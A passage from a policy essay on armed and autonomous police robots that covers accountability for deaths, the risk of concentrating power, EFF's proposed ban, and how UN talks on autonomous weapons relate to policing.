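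The test in *Graham* is also vague. To show that machines can handle vague law, MacIntosh imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the plausible interpretations of a case, then searches past decisions for a sound argument to support its choice. People who read the ruling might find it perfectly acceptable, so he concludes that machines can produce good enough law, and "good enough is all that law ever is." This may be acceptable in a contract dispute, but a machine should not in effect choose at random between shooting a man and waiting when the law would allow either.

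He also concedes that knowing what law is includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, so a robot that obeyed blindly would not fully understand the law. To take full part in the legal system, it would also need moral judgment. That would make it much more like an officer, and it might disobey the police.

### Who answers for the death?

In 2014, Heyns asked who is responsible if things go wrong when officers are less personally involved in using force (Common Dreams, 2014). EFF expects police and manufacturers to blame each other while trade secrecy claims block the investigation. Kristian predicts that makers, programmers and operators will all be protected from liability.

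A legislature could prevent much of this by deciding in advance who pays and who must keep records. But there would still be no person who decided to kill this particular man, because the chief chose a setting for everybody and the sergeant only sent the machine.

MacIntosh's comparison with ordinary delegation is weakest on accountability. Unlike a robot, an officer can explain herself to the family, lose her job or go to prison. In practice, though, officers seldom face criminal punishment. Grand juries brought no charges over the deaths of Garner, Barnes or Johnson. Making a named official approve each machine's rules, and answer for them, might give some families more accountability than they get now.

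### Officers who can refuse

The objection that machines could concentrate power in too few hands gets stronger as the machines get better. A ruler who wants to govern by force normally needs thousands of people to cooperate. Tokson argues that a ruler with automated police would need far fewer, and that in the extreme case one person could dominate an area without any human allies. The machines would follow orders and would not leak evidence of abuses to reporters.

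His example is from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Legislators and their staff barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down.

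Tokson wants courts to take this danger into account under the Fourth Amendment before an automated system has a monopoly of force anywhere. They should assume that police will use such systems widely and aggressively, and should consider whether a human was controlling a robot when they judge its use of force.

It is hard to justify a verdict on one shooting by citing a danger to democracy. Suppose a machine shoots a gunman who is about to kill the attendant. The shot is no less necessary because the city owns 500 such machines, and few judges would award the gunman damages to protect democracy. The danger comes from the whole fleet, so legislators can deal with it better than judges can. They could limit the number of armed machines or, as Tokson also suggests, let civilian boards approve or reject entire programs.

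Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers and police have often fired on crowds when ordered to. But a would-be dictator can't be sure beforehand that they will obey. Engineers might try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, as MacIntosh's ideal robot presumably would, but whoever controlled the software could remove the refusal from every copy in one update. If nobody could remove it, police would have armed machines that might also refuse lawful orders, and few people would want those either.

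Requiring a human to command each use of force means that someone can refuse, but this safeguard only works if there are enough humans. If one operator runs fifty armed robots, a mayor who wants to attack a protest needs one willing person instead of fifty. A law that requires human control should therefore also limit how many armed machines one person may operate.

### EFF's wider ban

EFF would ban armed police robots even when a human commands every use of force. Its main reason is that police tend to use new equipment far more widely than intended. Stingrays, devices that find cell phones by imitating a phone tower, were developed for foreign battlefields, but American police have used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. Kristian gives the example of SWAT teams, which police created for emergencies such as hostage-taking. Fewer than one in ten of their raids now involve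 that kind of danger.

These examples make it plausible that armed robots would spread too, although six years after the Dallas killing, no American police force had repeated it. EFF is especially worried that police would use armed robots against protesters.

The ban that EFF proposed in June 2026 covers less-lethal force, including ramming, and would also stop cities and states from buying armed machines. The rule against buying is sensible if EFF is right that it is much harder to take a technology away from police than to stop them from getting it. But a ban on armed machines could miss a machine that police arm on the spot, as they did in Dallas. *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) describes a New York City bill from that year that would have covered such cases by banning both armed robots and any police use of a robot in a way substantially likely to cause death.

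The case for banning remotely operated machines is weaker than the case for banning autonomous ones, because a human operator can show mercy, refuse an order and answer for what she did. A robot with a Taser might also save a barricaded man whom officers would otherwise shoot. EFF knows that its proposed ban has drawbacks, but it wants to prohibit the robots "even if their use might at first appear reasonable in uncommon circumstances". The Policing Project's *Police Robots* instead proposes balanced regulation, because robots can make the public safer.

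### Would a ban cost lives?

With the invented figures for the parking lot, forbidding machines to decide on force would lead to six more innocent deaths in every 1,000 encounters, assuming police have no other way to use the machine's better judgment. But they could still send an unarmed robot to get a close look or to shield the attendant. If that alone reduced the officers' mistakes from ten to six, the ban would lead to two more innocent deaths instead of six.

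Those two people would have lived only because the machine could recognize a gun and fire faster than any human. If someone proved that a machine could do this reliably on the street, supporters of a ban would have to defend letting such people die. They might argue that an obedient armed force could one day kill far more people. Nobody has yet proved that machines are this reliable, so a ban on autonomous force is not known to cause any deaths today.

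### The UN talks and the police

Most of these arguments began in a debate about war. In 2016 governments set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding agreement to guarantee meaningful human control over these weapons. The United States maintained in 2020 that the existing laws of war applied in full. The group works by consensus, so a few countries can block a decision. In 2025 Shany and Shereshevsky thought the group was unlikely to agree on a new treaty, and found that it could not even agree on meaningful human control.

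The subject was central to a UN conference on the convention in November 2026, according to Guariglia of EFF. Experts warned that few rules governed a technology that had advanced quickly. Governments began the talks without a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Even a successful treaty might not cover police. The convention applies to armed conflict and, since an amendment in 2001, expressly excludes riots and isolated violence. Rules for war and policing can also differ. For example, police may use tear gas on a crowd at home, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

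A more basic difference between soldiers and police is whom they may shoot. A soldier may generally attack enemy soldiers because of who they are, even if they are asleep, while police have to justify force by what a particular person is doing. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls the requirement on police a duty to individuate the use of force, and points out that the laws of war are never the only law that applies to autonomous weapons. A machine that could recognize an enemy tank might be useful to an army, but police can't tell from a uniform or vehicle whether they may shoot the man in the parking lot.

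Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law than in the laws of war for requiring human control, which strengthens the case for requiring it in policing. But American judges decide police cases under the Constitution, and people generally can't enforce the main human rights treaties directly in American courts. In the United States, such a requirement for police would most likely have to come from legislators, as it did in North Dakota.
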